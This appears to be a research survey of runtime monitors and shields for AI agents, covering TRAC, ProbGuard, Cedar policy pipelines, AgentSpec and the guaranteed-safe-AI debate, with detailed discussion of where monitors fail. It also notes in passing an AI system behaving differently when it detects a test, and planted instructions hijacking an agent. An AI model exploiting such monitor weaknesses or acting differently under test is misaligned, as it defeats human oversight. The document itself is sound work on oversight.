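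Position and speed can take infinitely many values, so shield builders usually lay a grid over them and treat each cell as one state. With 100 divisions per quantity, two quantities give 10,000 cells. A drone's position and velocity in three dimensions are six quantities, which give a trillion cells.

A coarser grid has fewer cells, but the shield must account for the system being anywhere within a larger cell. This uncertainty grows with each step, and in bad cases the algorithm marks every cell as dangerous.

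*Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2024) shows that changing the coordinates before drawing the grid can greatly reduce the computation needed. One of its examples is a satellite that circles a centre and must avoid obstacles. On an ordinary square grid, the satellite's circular path cuts across rows of cells. If the grid instead uses the satellite's angle and its distance from the centre, the path follows a single row, because the distance stays constant unless the satellite steers. This reduced the number of cells from 176,400 to 27,300 and the computing time from 2 minutes 41 seconds to 10 seconds.

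The improvement was greater for a ball that the shield had to keep bouncing. Brorholt and colleagues described the ball by its energy and velocity instead of height and velocity. Energy stays constant while the ball is in free flight, so a very coarse grid was enough. The number of cells fell from 520,000 to 650, and the computing time from 19 minutes to 1.3 seconds.

Finding such coordinates takes insight into the physics, and a similar choice can fail completely. When Brorholt and colleagues described the ball by energy and height, the algorithm marked every cell unsafe, because the ball can have the same energy and height whether it is rising or falling. For a pole balanced on a moving cart, they knew of no suitable constant, so they fitted a curve to a rough preliminary shield, which reduced the grid only from 900 cells to 400. All three shields covered just two quantities, so the experiments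 give little indication of how well the method would work with six.

The computation for the original ball took 19 minutes because the program simulated only selected points in each cell. A method that bounds every possible outcome took 41 hours. Sampling can miss a dangerous point between the samples.

Another approach is to use a symbolic algorithm, which works directly with descriptions of large sets of states instead of listing each state. For example, the description "level between 4 and 93 litres" covers 90 of the tank's levels. *Symbolic Model Checking: 10²⁰ States and Beyond* (Burch, Clarke and colleagues, 1990) showed the potential of this idea for checking hardware.

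Shields also seem to have a lot of regularity that such methods could exploit. Brorholt and colleagues compressed the ball's original 520,000-cell shield into a decision tree with 940 nodes, but only after computing the whole shield. A symbolic algorithm would have to find a short description while computing the shield, and irregular sets of states may not have one.

### Billions of states or small state spaces

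Published statements about the size limit seem to conflict. Könighofer and colleagues wrote in a 2025 review that the best shielding methods can handle "environments with billions of states". In 2026, Pranger and Könighofer, who both worked on that review, wrote that the current method in their TempestPy library restricts shielding to "small state spaces".

The two statements refer to different things. The review's source is a later version of the Pac-Man study, *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields* (2020). The environment in that study was enormous, but no single calculation covered all of it, and the shield had a short horizon. TempestPy uses explicit-state models, which list every state individually, and this limits how large a model it can handle. Pranger and Könighofer plan to add symbolic methods to overcome this limit.

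Stronger guarantees further reduce the size of the environment a shield can cover. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested shields with strict probabilistic guarantees in environments of 81 to about 100,000 states. The largest, also a version of Pac-Man, had a 1% limit on risk and was about ten million times smaller than the model in the earlier study.

Limiting the risk of a whole run can take a lot of computing resources because the shield may need to track how the agent reached its current state. Heck and colleagues describe a case where an action is acceptable only if the agent chose the safer option earlier. Even in a small environment, an agent with four choices at each of ten steps can make more than a million sequences of choices. Heck and colleagues found that building permissive shields of this kind can require large sets of recorded histories.

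A claim about the size of environment a shield can cover is therefore hard to interpret without the time horizon and the type of guarantee. Shields with guarantees over complete runs have been tested on environments with closer to a hundred thousand states than billions.

### Agents that read open text

No grid or list of states can cover everything a language model might read, because a vocabulary of 100,000 word pieces allows 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible messages of 1,000 pieces. Symbolic methods don't help much, because nobody has a short formula for the set of messages that would lead an agent to do harm.

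A shield for such an agent has to use a few facts about the situation instead of the text, as Baheri and Wei's did. The size of the environment then matters less than whether those facts capture everything relevant to the harm and whether a labeler can recognise them reliably.

Office agents also may not need a shield's foresight. Unlike the tank's controller, an agent that handles email can nearly always decline to act, and not sending a message rarely makes a disaster unavoidable. A monitor can enforce a rule such as "never ship before payment" by remembering past events, without a model of how customers behave.

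Foresight is valuable when an early step removes later options. An agent replacing an access key might delete the old key before testing the new one. Each step is permitted on its own, but in this order they can lock everyone out. A shield with a small model of the key system could block the deletion until the test succeeds. Shields suit cases like this well because the relevant part of the world is software with known behaviour.

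### The proposal for "guaranteed safe AI"

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes applying the same basic idea to much more powerful systems. Its approach combines a world model that describes how an AI system affects its surroundings, a specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in that model.

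A proof covers every situation in the model, while tests cover only the situations somebody thought to try. A capable system may find others, or behave differently when it detects a test. The model can include ranges and probabilities, as the tank's model did for the flow of water, so it doesn't have to predict the world exactly. AI systems could write much of the model and search for the proof. Nobody would have to trust the system that found the proof, because a small, separate program could check each step.

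In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson objects that a proof applies to symbols, and that the harms people fear most involve parts of the world too complex to model accurately enough. For example, whether a new molecule will poison people depends on the human body, and whether a message will manipulate its reader depends on the reader's mind. Even with a perfect theory of either, nobody could make the measurements needed to apply it.

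Making the model more cautious only partly answers this objection, because if it treats every unknown effect as possibly harmful, the verifier will reject nearly everything useful. But assuming that unknown effects are harmless makes the proof worthless whenever one of them does cause harm. A shield for the water tank avoids this problem only because engineers know roughly how fast water flows through a pipe.

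Defenders can reply that a useful guarantee often needs a much smaller model. For example, it may be possible to prove that a DNA synthesis machine's controller prints only sequences from an approved list, even though nobody can prove that the machine will never contribute to an epidemic. The proof would require a model of the machine and its software, but not of the human body. Engineers already protect railways in a similar way. They prove that the signals never let two trains into the same section of track, and they don't try to predict what each driver will do.

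This reply is convincing for harms that must pass through a narrow, well-understood point, such as a valve, a payment system or a synthesis machine. It is much weaker for persuasion, fraud or bad advice, which can happen in ordinary conversation. The approved list also leaves part of the problem to biologists, who must decide which sequences belong on it, and no proof about the machine can correct their mistakes.

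Larger world models would be practical if AI wrote them, but people would still need to check whether they are right. A proof checker can't do this, because a proof can be valid even when the model it relies on is wrong. A reviewer could have found the wrong assumption about oxygen in the small model behind the Seaquest shield. Finding a similar mistake among thousands of machine-written assumptions about a hospital or a power grid would take far more expert time, and the proof wouldn't help locate it.

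## Temporal rules checked against an agent's event log

A monitor that only checks the order of events needs just the rule and a record of what has happened so far, not a model of a hospital, a power grid or a customer. Alamdari and colleagues built such a monitor, TRAC (Temporal Rule Assessment and Compliance), for language-model agents whose inner workings the operator can't inspect.

In TRAC, a labeler, usually a language model, reads each step of a session and decides which statements from a fixed list are true, such as "payment confirmed" or "product shipped". An algorithm then updates an LTL formula with these labels and gives one of three verdicts: violated, satisfied, or undecided so far. The algorithm keeps track of the order of events, so the labeler only has to interpret each step.

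### Rewriting the rule after each event

The algorithm relies on formula progression, a technique that replaces the formula after each step with whatever the rest of the session still has to satisfy. One way to write "do not ship until payment is confirmed" is ¬ship U paid, where ¬ means "not" and U means "until". Call this formula R. Progression rewrites any formula "A until B" as

B holds now, or (A holds now, and "A until B" holds from the next step on).

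In R, A is "not shipping" and B is "paid". A single step can therefore change R in three ways:

| What happens in the step | Calculation | What remains of the rule | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer asks about colours | false or (true and R) | R | Undecided |
| The payment goes through | true or (true and R) | true | Satisfied |
| The agent ships the product | false or (false and R) | false | Violated |

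If the agent ships and the payment arrives within the same step, the result is "satisfied", whichever came first. The steps must therefore be small enough to separate the events whose order the rule checks.

The calculation uses only the labels and the formula, so TRAC needs no world model, unlike the shield for the water tank. TRAC finds a violation only when the events so far have broken the rule, so it doesn't matter how customers or warehouses behave.

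The drawback is that basic TRAC checks actions only after the agent has taken them, and it has no way to stop the agent. An engineer could place it in a gateway, label each action before it runs, and refuse any action that would turn the formula false. This would work for shipping but badly for a rule in one of the team's tests, which lets an agent pick up a knife only if it cuts something within the next four steps. By the fourth step, refusing an action won't make the agent cut anything, and there may be nothing left to cut. The gateway would have to intervene when the agent reaches for the knife, which requires predicting whether the agent will cut something in time.

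### Progression compared with automata

The more common way to monitor an LTL formula is to first convert it into an automaton, like Schneider's two-state file monitor. Alamdari and colleagues chose progression partly for convenience. Operators can add or remove a rule without rebuilding anything, provided the labeler already covers the statements in it. Operators can also tell from the remaining formula which rule the agent broke, or what the agent still has to do.

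Winkler, Klassen and colleagues (2026) found in *Progression- vs Automata-based Anticipatory Monitoring of LTL over Finite Traces (Extended Version)* that progression also handles large sets of rules better. They used software to extract rules from the event logs of real business processes, then combined the rules for each process into one formula. With a limit of three minutes per case, the automaton method finished 2,621 of 3,637 cases and progression finished 3,535. Nearly all the automaton method's failures occurred while it was building the automaton, which can take doubly exponential time. Where both methods finished, automata were about twice as fast. In the worst case, progression can double the length of the formula at each step, but this rarely happened in the tests.

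TRAC's simple form of progression can fail to detect a violation that is already certain. If one rule requires the agent to ship an order eventually and another forbids it from ever shipping that order, no session can satisfy both, yet TRAC's verdict stays "undecided" until the agent ships. The version by Winkler and colleagues avoids this by running a solver after each step to check whether any continuation could still satisfy the combined formula. These checks took 62% of its running time on average.

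Other rules stay undecided because, like the earlier rule about payment confirmations, they can always still be met. Alamdari and colleagues give the example of a rule that a valid invoice must eventually be paid. Winkler and colleagues use a variant of LTL for sequences that end, and this variant adds the verdict "currently violated". If the log ends with an invoice unpaid, that verdict becomes final.

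However, the same variant changes the meaning of R. A plain "until" requires the payment to happen at some point, so if a customer asks one question and leaves, R would count as violated when the log closes. The English sentence doesn't reveal this problem, so whoever writes the formula has to notice it and use a weaker form of "until".

### Language models as judges of whole logs

Alamdari and colleagues compared TRAC with a simpler method, which gives a language model the whole log and the rules in English and asks which rules the agent broke. Several language-model agents attempted tasks in three simulated environments: a delivery puzzle with one truck and 20 packages (27 rules), a text-based cooking game (4 rules), and a text-based science laboratory (5 rules). One rule required the agent to deliver package 2 before package 1, and another required it to measure a substance's temperature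 before putting the substance in a box.

Each auditing method then had to find every violation in the logs. Some judges received only the log and the rules. Others also received examples of obeying and breaking each rule. A third group received all of this plus a correct list of the statements that were true at each step. TRAC used the same language models, but only as labelers.

Across 40 runs per method, TRAC achieved the highest F1 scores, which combine the share of a method's findings that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. Small models labeling for TRAC did better than the largest models judging alone, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, which costs far more to run. Giving the judges the correct labels did not reliably help them, so their main difficulty seems to have been tracking the order of events rather than recognizing the events.

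The comparison favours TRAC in one respect, because the answer key came from TRAC itself, run with perfect labels, so only labeling errors could lower its score. The researchers had translated the cooking and laboratory rules into LTL by hand, and any mistranslation would have counted against the judges, which worked from the English. The experiment is good evidence for dividing the work this way, but it doesn't test whether the formulas express what people meant.

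A second set of experiments removed the labeling problem. The researchers generated artificial logs with lines such as "Step 5: Observed a red oval (number 19) alongside a deer", and asked models whether each log satisfied a rule. The events were random, so a model couldn't rely on expectations such as a payment usually following an invoice. Half the logs satisfied the rule, so guessing would be right half the time. The simple rule required one event followed at some later point by another, while the complex rule branched into 16 permitted sequences of events.

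| What the researchers increased | Range | Simple rule | Complex rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps between the relevant events | 1 to 1,000 | Smaller models declined from a gap of about 10 and fell to near chance; frontier models stayed accurate | Frontier models declined too; smaller models fell to chance |
| Rules to check at once | 1 to 20 | Smaller models declined markedly | Frontier models declined too |
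| Objects described in each step | From one to several | Smaller models declined; frontier models stayed accurate | Frontier models declined too |

Wording the rules more precisely or adding the LTL formula to the prompt did not reliably improve results. The researchers did not run TRAC on these logs, because it makes no mistakes on them when the labels are correct.

The models in these studies date from 2024 and 2025, so the exact points at which they failed are probably out of date. They also had no tools. A current model that can run code might write a short program to check the order of events, but that program would be a monitor much like TRAC's.

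### What one wrong label does

The soundness proof by Alamdari and colleagues, described earlier, covers satisfaction as well as violation. Once TRAC reports a rule as satisfied, nothing later in the session can break it. The proof holds only if the labeler never assigns a wrong label or omits a relevant one.

Progression makes a single labeling mistake permanent. If the labeler marks a promise to pay as a payment, as in the earlier example, R becomes "true". Later correct labels can't undo this, because the algorithm always rewrites "true" as "true". If the labeler instead misses a real payment, a proper shipment counts as a violation, and later labels can't undo that either.

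The researchers therefore also built a version that restarts the rule after each verdict, so that one mistake no longer switches it off for the rest of the session. They used this version in the comparison with judges. Restarting creates a new problem with R, though. If "paid" is true only at the moment of payment, the rule restarts immediately afterwards and treats the shipment in the next step as a violation. The label has to mean "the customer has paid", which remains true after the payment.

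Labeling accuracy depended heavily on the environment. The six models scored 98% to 99% in the science laboratory and 87% to 99% in the cooking game, where the smallest model was the least accurate. In the delivery puzzle, all six scored between 77% and 79%. Using a larger model made no difference there, perhaps because statements such as "this area of the truck is free" depend more on earlier actions than on the text of the current step.

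Even with 99% label accuracy, a session of 100 steps contains at least one wrong label 63% of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), assuming each step has one relevant label and errors are independent. Many of these errors won't change a verdict, but for R, one false "paid" label is enough to do so.

The best remedy is to take labels from software wherever possible. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) describes a system whose rules can refer to the outputs of earlier tool calls. "Paid" could then mean that the payment system returned a confirmation, so a promise in the chat wouldn't count. This works only for facts that some tool records. Alamdari and colleagues also mention a rule to greet the customer warmly, which still needs a model's judgement.

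A label must also refer to the right object. If a customer places two orders, paying for one shouldn't allow the agent to ship the other. Ordinary LTL has no variables, so it needs a separate formula for each order. The delivery puzzle, for instance, repeats the rule "load this package at most once" for 12 packages. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) instead derives its rule language from first-order LTL, in which one formula can cover every order. The labeler must then identify the order as well as the payment.

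### Forecasting violations by sampling the agent

To act before a violation, an extended version of TRAC estimates what the agent is about to do. At each step it has the agent's own model generate several possible continuations, up to three steps long. It labels them, applies the formula to each, and counts how many break a rule. If that share reaches a threshold, it intervenes. The researchers tried three interventions:

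- generating five new outputs and choosing the one with the fewest predicted violations;
- adding the remaining part of the rule, in plain language, to the agent's prompt;
- giving the step to a copy of the model whose prompt contains the rules but not the task.

Alamdari and colleagues ran each method 40 times in each environment. For every combination of model and environment, at least one intervention reduced the violation rate. The agents' task scores, based on packages delivered or progress through the task, did not fall significantly. The main drawback is added computing time, because the system generates and labels steps that the agent never takes.

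"At least one" is a modest result, because an operator has to find out which intervention works for a particular agent. The violations also became rarer but did not disappear. The researchers deliberately chose agents that broke rules fairly often, and sampling is much less useful when violations are rare. If a violation has a 10% chance of occurring in the next three steps, five independent samples will all contain no violation 59% of the time.

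The sampled continuations also contain no new input, so the forecast leaves out whatever a customer might say or a tool might return next. TRAC does not need a world model to check past events, but its forecasts are less informed without one.

### ProbGuard: forecasting from past runs

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) bases its forecasts on recordings of the agent's past runs. In one example, a household robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. Experts choose a few yes-or-no questions, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen, and each combination of answers is one state. ProbGuard then counts how often the agent moved from each state to each other state. These counts yield a Markov chain, which gives the probability of each next state given the current one.

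Some dangerous moves may never have occurred in the recordings, so ProbGuard adds one imaginary observation to the count for every move that the experts consider possible. If the agent left a state 20 times and three moves from it are possible, a move that never occurred gets a probability of 1/23, or about 4%, instead of zero.

While the agent works, ProbGuard calculates the probability that the agent will stay safe from its current state onwards, and intervenes when this falls below a threshold. The calculation assumes that the agent will keep behaving as it did in the recordings, whereas the probabilistic shields described earlier assume that it will act as safely as possible after its next action.

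The guarantee is that, with enough recorded runs, the estimated probability of staying safe is within a chosen margin of the true one, with a chosen level of confidence. For a margin of 10 percentage points and 95% confidence, the household tasks would need 530 to 100,000 runs each. The same guarantee was impractical for self-driving cars, and a weaker one would need 185 to 1,016 runs. Wang and colleagues used 30 runs per household task or driving scenario, so the guarantee doesn't apply to their results, which show how the monitor performed in practice.

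The driving tests used a simulator whose driver is a mixture of neural networks and hand-written logic, not a language model. ProbGuard gave a warning before the violation or collision in all seven scenarios. With a threshold of 0.3, it raised no false alarms on safe drives, and its average warning time ranged from 0.01 to 15.84 seconds. The shortest warnings are useless because the monitor's calculation takes about a tenth of a second. A threshold of 0.7 extended the longest warning to 38.66 seconds, but the false alarm rate was 75% at a threshold of 0.5 and 100% at 0.7.

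In the household tests, the agent ran on GPT-4o-mini. ProbGuard either stopped the agent or added to its prompt a warning naming the rule at risk and the current state.

| Response | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
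| Warn | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

Stopping the agent at the strictest threshold prevented nearly all unsafe runs, but the agent completed only about one task in ten. Compared with the most lenient stopping rule, warning the agent halved the share of unsafe runs, and the agent completed almost as many tasks. As with the Claude Code classifier, false alarms do less damage when the agent can try something else.

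### When the agent's behaviour changes

Wang and colleagues collect all recordings before deployment and don't update the Markov chain afterwards. If a company then changes the agent's model, prompt or tools, ProbGuard still predicts the old agent's behaviour. Suppose that when a robot left the kitchen with the stove on, it came back in time in 95% of the recorded cases, but after an update it takes on more errands and comes back in time in only 70%. ProbGuard still calculates 95%, which is above a threshold of 0.9, so it gives no warning.

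The accuracy guarantee doesn't cover this case, because it holds only if the recordings come from the agent being monitored. Even without an update, an attacker who plants instructions in a file could make the agent behave differently from the recordings. ProbGuard's own warnings could have the same effect, since the agent received no warnings in the recorded runs.

The guarantee also doesn't show that the experts chose the right facts, a weakness it shares with Baheri and Wei's certificate. If the facts don't include how long the robot has been away, absences of one minute and nine minutes look the same, and more recordings won't correct the estimate.

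Other monitors that learn from past runs have the same weakness. *PrefixGuard* (2026) describes one that learns an automaton from agents' logs and checks temporal rules against it. The paper notes that the resulting probabilities depend on how well the learned transitions describe future runs. Its automatically formed event groups are also imprecise. For example, the "write" group contains some of the agent's replies as well as its tool actions.

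TRAC's check of past events doesn't depend on how the agent usually behaves. Shipping before payment makes R false whether the agent is old, new or hijacked, as long as the labeler recognises both events in that agent's wording. TRAC's forecasts also adapt to an update, because the samples come from the model currently in use. ProbGuard needs new recordings after each significant change, and it needs hundreds or thousands of them if the operator also wants the guarantee.

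## A hospital policy turned into rules by hand and by a language model

The tests of TRAC used at most 27 rules, each precise enough to write as a formula. An organisation's written policy may be longer and is often less precise. Two studies from 2026 turned the same policy for medical-record agents into enforceable rules, one by hand and one with a language model.

In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) wanted to test safety rules on MedAgentBench, a set of 300 tasks in which an agent looks up patients, records measurements and orders medication in a simulated hospital system. The benchmark had no safety policy, so they generated one. GPT-5.2 drafted 50 requirements from a description of the agent and its tools. An automated hazard analysis then produced 5,138 more candidates, which sampling and merging reduced to 38. The policy is plausible, but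 it is not from a real hospital and no clinician reviewed its 88 requirements.

### Why only 23 requirements became code

Hong and colleagues sorted the requirements by whether ordinary program code could enforce them.

| Group | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Not a rule the agent could follow | 31 | The system should not store personal data permanently |
| Needs judgement about language or conduct | 23 | Stay neutral and avoid offering medical judgement |
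| Enforceable, but needs medical knowledge | 10 | Use suitable dosage units for each medication |
| Enforceable, and already in the benchmark | 1 | – |
| Enforceable, and coded by hand | 23 | Open records only for patient care |

The team therefore coded 23 of the 34 requirements that code could enforce and left out ten of the others because it had no medical expert. The programming was mostly easy, since nearly half of the 34 need only a check on the details of a request, and just five need the monitor to track the order of events or the flow of information. A language model could draft the dosage rules in minutes, but someone with medical training would still have to check them.

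### A generator and two critics

*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, by Mondl, Maisel and Brock at the company Sondera, describes a pipeline that writes such rules automatically:

1. A program lists the agent's tools and the arguments each one accepts.
2. Gemini 3 Pro reads this list, the agent's instructions and the policy, and drafts rules in Cedar.
3. A deterministic critic, built on Cedar's own software, checks the syntax, compares the rules with the list of tools, and looks for rules that conflict or have no effect. It returns any errors to the generator, which gets up to three retries.
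4. A language-model critic, made of two Gemini 2.5 Flash steps, assesses whether the rules match the meaning of the policy and sends back its criticism.

The finished rules run in a separate engine that blocks the agent's action if anything fails. Instructions planted in a document can't make the engine skip a rule.

The deterministic critic shows only that the rules are well formed and compatible, although Mondl and colleagues call them "formally verified". A rule can pass all of this critic's checks and still misstate the policy. Proving that the rules match the policy would require an approved formal version of the policy to compare them with, and none existed. Only the second critic, a model checking another model's work, looks for errors of meaning.

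One clause, for example, requires the agent to retrieve only the information it needs. The Cedar version forbids any request for more than 50 results. A comment beside the rule calls this number a heuristic, and neither the policy nor the hand-written code contains such a limit. Fifty may be reasonable, but a doctor reviewing years of blood tests could need more. Hong and colleagues also note that engineers can make a vague requirement enforceable by replacing it with a more precise one, and they treat this as a decision about cost and remaining risk. In the pipeline, such a decision can be mistaken for a direct translation of the policy.

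### What the replay measured

Hong and colleagues had run a GPT-5 agent with three sets of tools. The first set let it send generic web requests, the second had a separate tool for each operation, and the third added the 23 hand-coded checks. They also ran 50 adversarial tasks where a simulated user tried to get the agent to break a rule. Mondl and colleagues replayed recordings of these runs through their Cedar rules and counted a run as blocked if the rules refused at least one action.

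| Tasks | Agent's tools | Runs that broke a hand-coded rule | Runs blocked by the generated rules | Blocked among runs that tried to write a record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Generic requests | 39% | 91 of 300 | 89 of 89 |
| Ordinary | Separate tools | 23% | 173 of 300 | 79 of 84 |
| Ordinary | Separate tools with checks | 0% | 167 of 300 | 85 of 86 |
| Adversarial | Generic requests | 78% | 36 of 50 | 34 of 34 |
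| Adversarial | Separate tools | 62% | 41 of 50 | 33 of 33 |
| Adversarial | Separate tools with checks | 0% | 42 of 49 | 32 of 32 |

The zeros follow from the design, because the hand-coded checks refuse every action that breaks one of the 23 rules. The same checks also count the violations, so the count can't reveal mistakes in the checks. Mondl and colleagues interpret the 167 blocked runs as violations of the rest of the policy, which the hand-coded checks don't cover.

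Some of the blocked runs probably did break the policy, but the study measured coverage, not usefulness, and reports no check of whether they did. On the ordinary tasks, which don't try to provoke violations, the generated rules blocked 94% to 100% of the runs that tried to write a record. A monitor that blocked every write would score 100% in every row of the last column, so these figures give no evidence that the rules can distinguish dangerous writes from proper ones.

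The earlier results allow a rough estimate of how many successful runs the rules blocked. With the hand-coded checks, the agent completed 67% of the ordinary tasks, so it failed about 100. If Mondl and colleagues replayed those same runs, at least about 67 of the 167 blocked runs had completed their task, even if the rules blocked every failed run. Some of these completed runs may still have broken the policy, for example by skipping a confirmation, because the benchmark scores only the result. A live agent might also have recovered after a block, which a replay of old recordings can't show.

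Of the 167 blocked runs, 82 never tried to write, although Mondl and colleagues state that the rules can't block such runs. Several of the generated rules also apply to reading records.

### Which rules did the blocking

The published rule set contains 39 rules that block actions, but only 19 of them come from the policy text. Claude Opus 4.7 transcribed the other 20 from the code of the hand-built version, because the policy text didn't contain those constraints and Mondl and colleagues wanted a fair comparison. The transcribed rules account for about a third of all refusals (917 of 2,758). Comments in the files show that at least two of the 19 rules from the policy text were also adjusted to match the hand-built code.

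It is therefore unclear how much of the policy the pipeline covered. Mondl and colleagues write that their rules cover "substantially more" of it than the hand-coded ones, but they give no count out of 88. The 19 rules refer to 17 numbered clauses, and the policy file has 56, according to the comments. One clause can contain several requirements, so the 17 clauses could contain more or fewer than 23 requirements.

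A few rules did most of the blocking:

| Generated rule | Source | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Restate the patient's identity and get confirmation before writing | Policy | 416 |
| Write nothing without explicit confirmation | Policy | 416 |
| Stop after a tool error | Policy | 346 |
| Mark every order for a test or procedure as urgent | Hand-built code | 280 |
| Look up the patient before writing | Hand-built code | 175 |
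| Don't backdate an entry without permission | Policy | 174 |
| Don't repeat a failed write | Policy | 173 |

The first two rules test the same yes-or-no fact, so each missing confirmation is counted twice. That fact is true only if the agent has restated the patient's identity and the user has confirmed it in their latest message. Separate code works this out from the conversation, which makes it a labeler. If it fails to recognise a confirmation, both rules block a proper write. For another rule, the code checks for words such as "reviewed" or "none" to decide whether the user has confirmed an allergy review. The Cedar engine always returns the same result for the same facts, but those facts depend on word patterns. The pipeline generates only the Cedar rules, so someone has to supply and test this code.

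The rule about tool errors is stricter than the policy clause it is based on. The clause requires the agent to stop, report the failure and propose safe next steps. The Cedar rule forbids every tool call while the last one counts as an error. Another rule forbids retrying a failed write with the same clinical content, even if the agent has corrected something else, such as a missing date.

Together, these two rules can penalise an agent for correcting a request that the hand-coded checks rejected. Those checks return an error that explains the problem, and the agent often fixes the request and tries again. In a replay, the second attempt would look like a violation. This probably accounts for some of the 167 blocked runs, though Mondl and colleagues don't report which rules blocked which runs.

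Two rules about urgent orders are reasonable separately but combine badly. The hand-built code accepts only urgent orders, apparently because the benchmark's tasks call for them. The policy forbids marking an order as urgent unless the user has asked for that, and the pipeline turned this clause into a rule. Together, the rules always block an order marked "routine", and they block one marked "urgent" unless the user asked for urgency. An ordinary blood test can get through only if the agent leaves the priority blank. A search for logical contradictions wouldn't find this problem, because an urgent order at the user's request satisfies both rules.

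An earlier version of the policy's urgency rule was even worse. According to a comment in the files, it blocked urgent orders even when the user had asked for them.

### Whether the hand-written checks made the agent less useful

Hong and colleagues measured usefulness on MedAgentBench and on two other benchmarks for which they had coded every enforceable requirement. On all three, the agent's instructions included the full policy both with and without the checks.

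| Agent | Model | Tasks completed without checks | Tasks completed with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline service | GPT-4o | 36% | 48% |
| Airline service | GPT-5 | 68% | 70% |
| In-car assistant | GPT-5 | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records | GPT-5 | 59% | 67% |

Only the last two improvements are statistically significant. The medical agent also completed 64% of its tasks with generic web requests and no checks, and the difference between 64% and 67% could easily be due to chance. The results give no sign that the checks did harm, but they are weaker evidence that checks generally help.

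Based on the recordings, Hong and colleagues suggest that the checks help because a refusal keeps the agent from finishing with a wrong result and shows it what to change. This matches the experience with Claude Code's classifier and ProbGuard's warnings. A monitor's usefulness therefore depends partly on its error messages, which a count of blocked runs doesn't measure.

The conditions favoured the hand-written checks, however. The team tested each one against the benchmark's own data, so they would probably have noticed a check that blocked the expected solution. The rule that accepts only urgent orders does no harm in the benchmark, where the expected orders are urgent, but it would be absurd in a hospital.

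### Model-written rules for robots, programs and cars

Generated rules need testing on harmless cases as well as harmful ones. *AGENTSPEC* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) reports tests on both for one of three kinds of agent. A rule in the paper's language, AgentSpec, specifies an event, a condition to check and a response. For example, a rule might check before a money transfer whether the recipient is a family member and, if not, prompt the user.

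They first wrote 12 rules by hand for a simulated household robot. The rules prevented every hazardous task in ten categories, such as fire and electric shock. The share of safe tasks the robot completed fell slightly, from 58.62% to 54.26%.

OpenAI's o1 then wrote rules for each agent, using three sample rules and a description of the agent and its tools. For the household robot and an agent that runs code, o1 also received a tenth of the risky cases as examples, and the researchers tested its rules on the rest.

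| Agent | Generated rules | Risky cases in the test | Risky cases stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs program code | 25 | 675 | 87.26% |
| Household robot | 10 | 225 | 95.56% |
| Self-driving car | 6 | 8 | 62.5% |

Only the robot's test has figures for precision (the share of stopped cases that were really risky) and recall (the share of risky cases that the rules stopped). Wang and colleagues report 95.56% precision and 70.96% recall, but they also give 95.56% as the share of risky cases stopped, which is recall.

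The two labels are probably reversed. The rules would have stopped 215 of the 225 risky cases, which is 95.56%. If they also stopped 88 safe tasks, 215 of the 303 stopped cases were risky, which gives 70.96%. On this reading, the generated rules missed few hazards, but nearly three in ten of the tasks they stopped were harmless.

The individual rules fit this explanation. One guideline was not to pour liquids in ways that lead to unsafe results, and o1 turned it into a ban on all pouring, including watering a houseplant. The hand-written rule checked what the liquid would land on and prevented 96 risky scenarios.

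The tests of the other two agents measured only risky cases, so they have the same weakness as the Cedar replay. A rule that stopped every program would have scored 100% on the code test. o1's collision rule made the car brake to a sudden halt whenever an obstacle came within five metres. The test counted this as a success, although sudden braking in traffic can cause an accident. The hand-written rule adjusted the car's distances for following, yielding and overtaking.

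The generated rules also had gaps. Some rules for the code agent protected only the system files named in the examples, not similar ones, and a rule about lit candles never checked whether the robot was holding one. A newer model than o1 would probably make fewer such mistakes. Wang and colleagues recommend giving the model more precise requirements, but then people have to decide in advance which kinds of pouring are safe.

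## Access policies proved against an approved target

The pipeline that turned the hospital policy into Cedar rules had no formal statement of what the policy meant, so it could check only whether the rules were well formed and free of conflicts. *AUTOCEDAR* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that first builds such a statement, called the target, which a person or a language model approves in small pieces. A language model then writes the policy, and a verifier either proves that the policy meets the target or returns an access request that the policy handles wrongly.

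Checking only that a policy is valid is a weak safeguard, because current models rarely write invalid ones. Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers (2026), in *RAISE*, had GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 write Cedar policies for 375 requirements, with one attempt at each. Over 97% of the policies were valid Cedar, but only about a third passed a set of formal checks on their meaning. For example, one requirement lets finance managers make payments only during business hours. The invoice must also have been approved, unless the manager is on the corporate network. The obvious way to write this exception is to add a separate rule that permits payments from the corporate network. That rule is valid Cedar, but it also permits payments outside business hours.

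### From sentences to conditions

Vatsa and colleagues explain AutoCedar with the example of a musician who shares her new album through a web app. The table gives the result for each of the six sentences in her requirements, from a run in which Claude Haiku 5.5 wrote the pieces and a model reviewed them.

| Sentence | Result |
|---|---|
| An introduction about sharing the album | No requirement |
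| Requests not described here are denied | The lists of permitted downloads and streams are complete |
| Band members may download any track | The user belongs to the band that made the track's album |
| The producer may also download any track | The user is a producer |
| No one may download a track that is under embargo | The track is not under embargo |
| Fans may stream a track once it is released | The user is a fan, and the track is released |

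AutoCedar starts with the Cedar schema, which lists the kinds of users and objects, their properties, and the possible actions. In the example run, the model linked each track to an album, each album to a band, and each band to its members. If it had instead given each user a simple label such as "band member", a member of any band could have downloaded the album. The reviewer has to catch any mistake in the schema, because all later checks use it.

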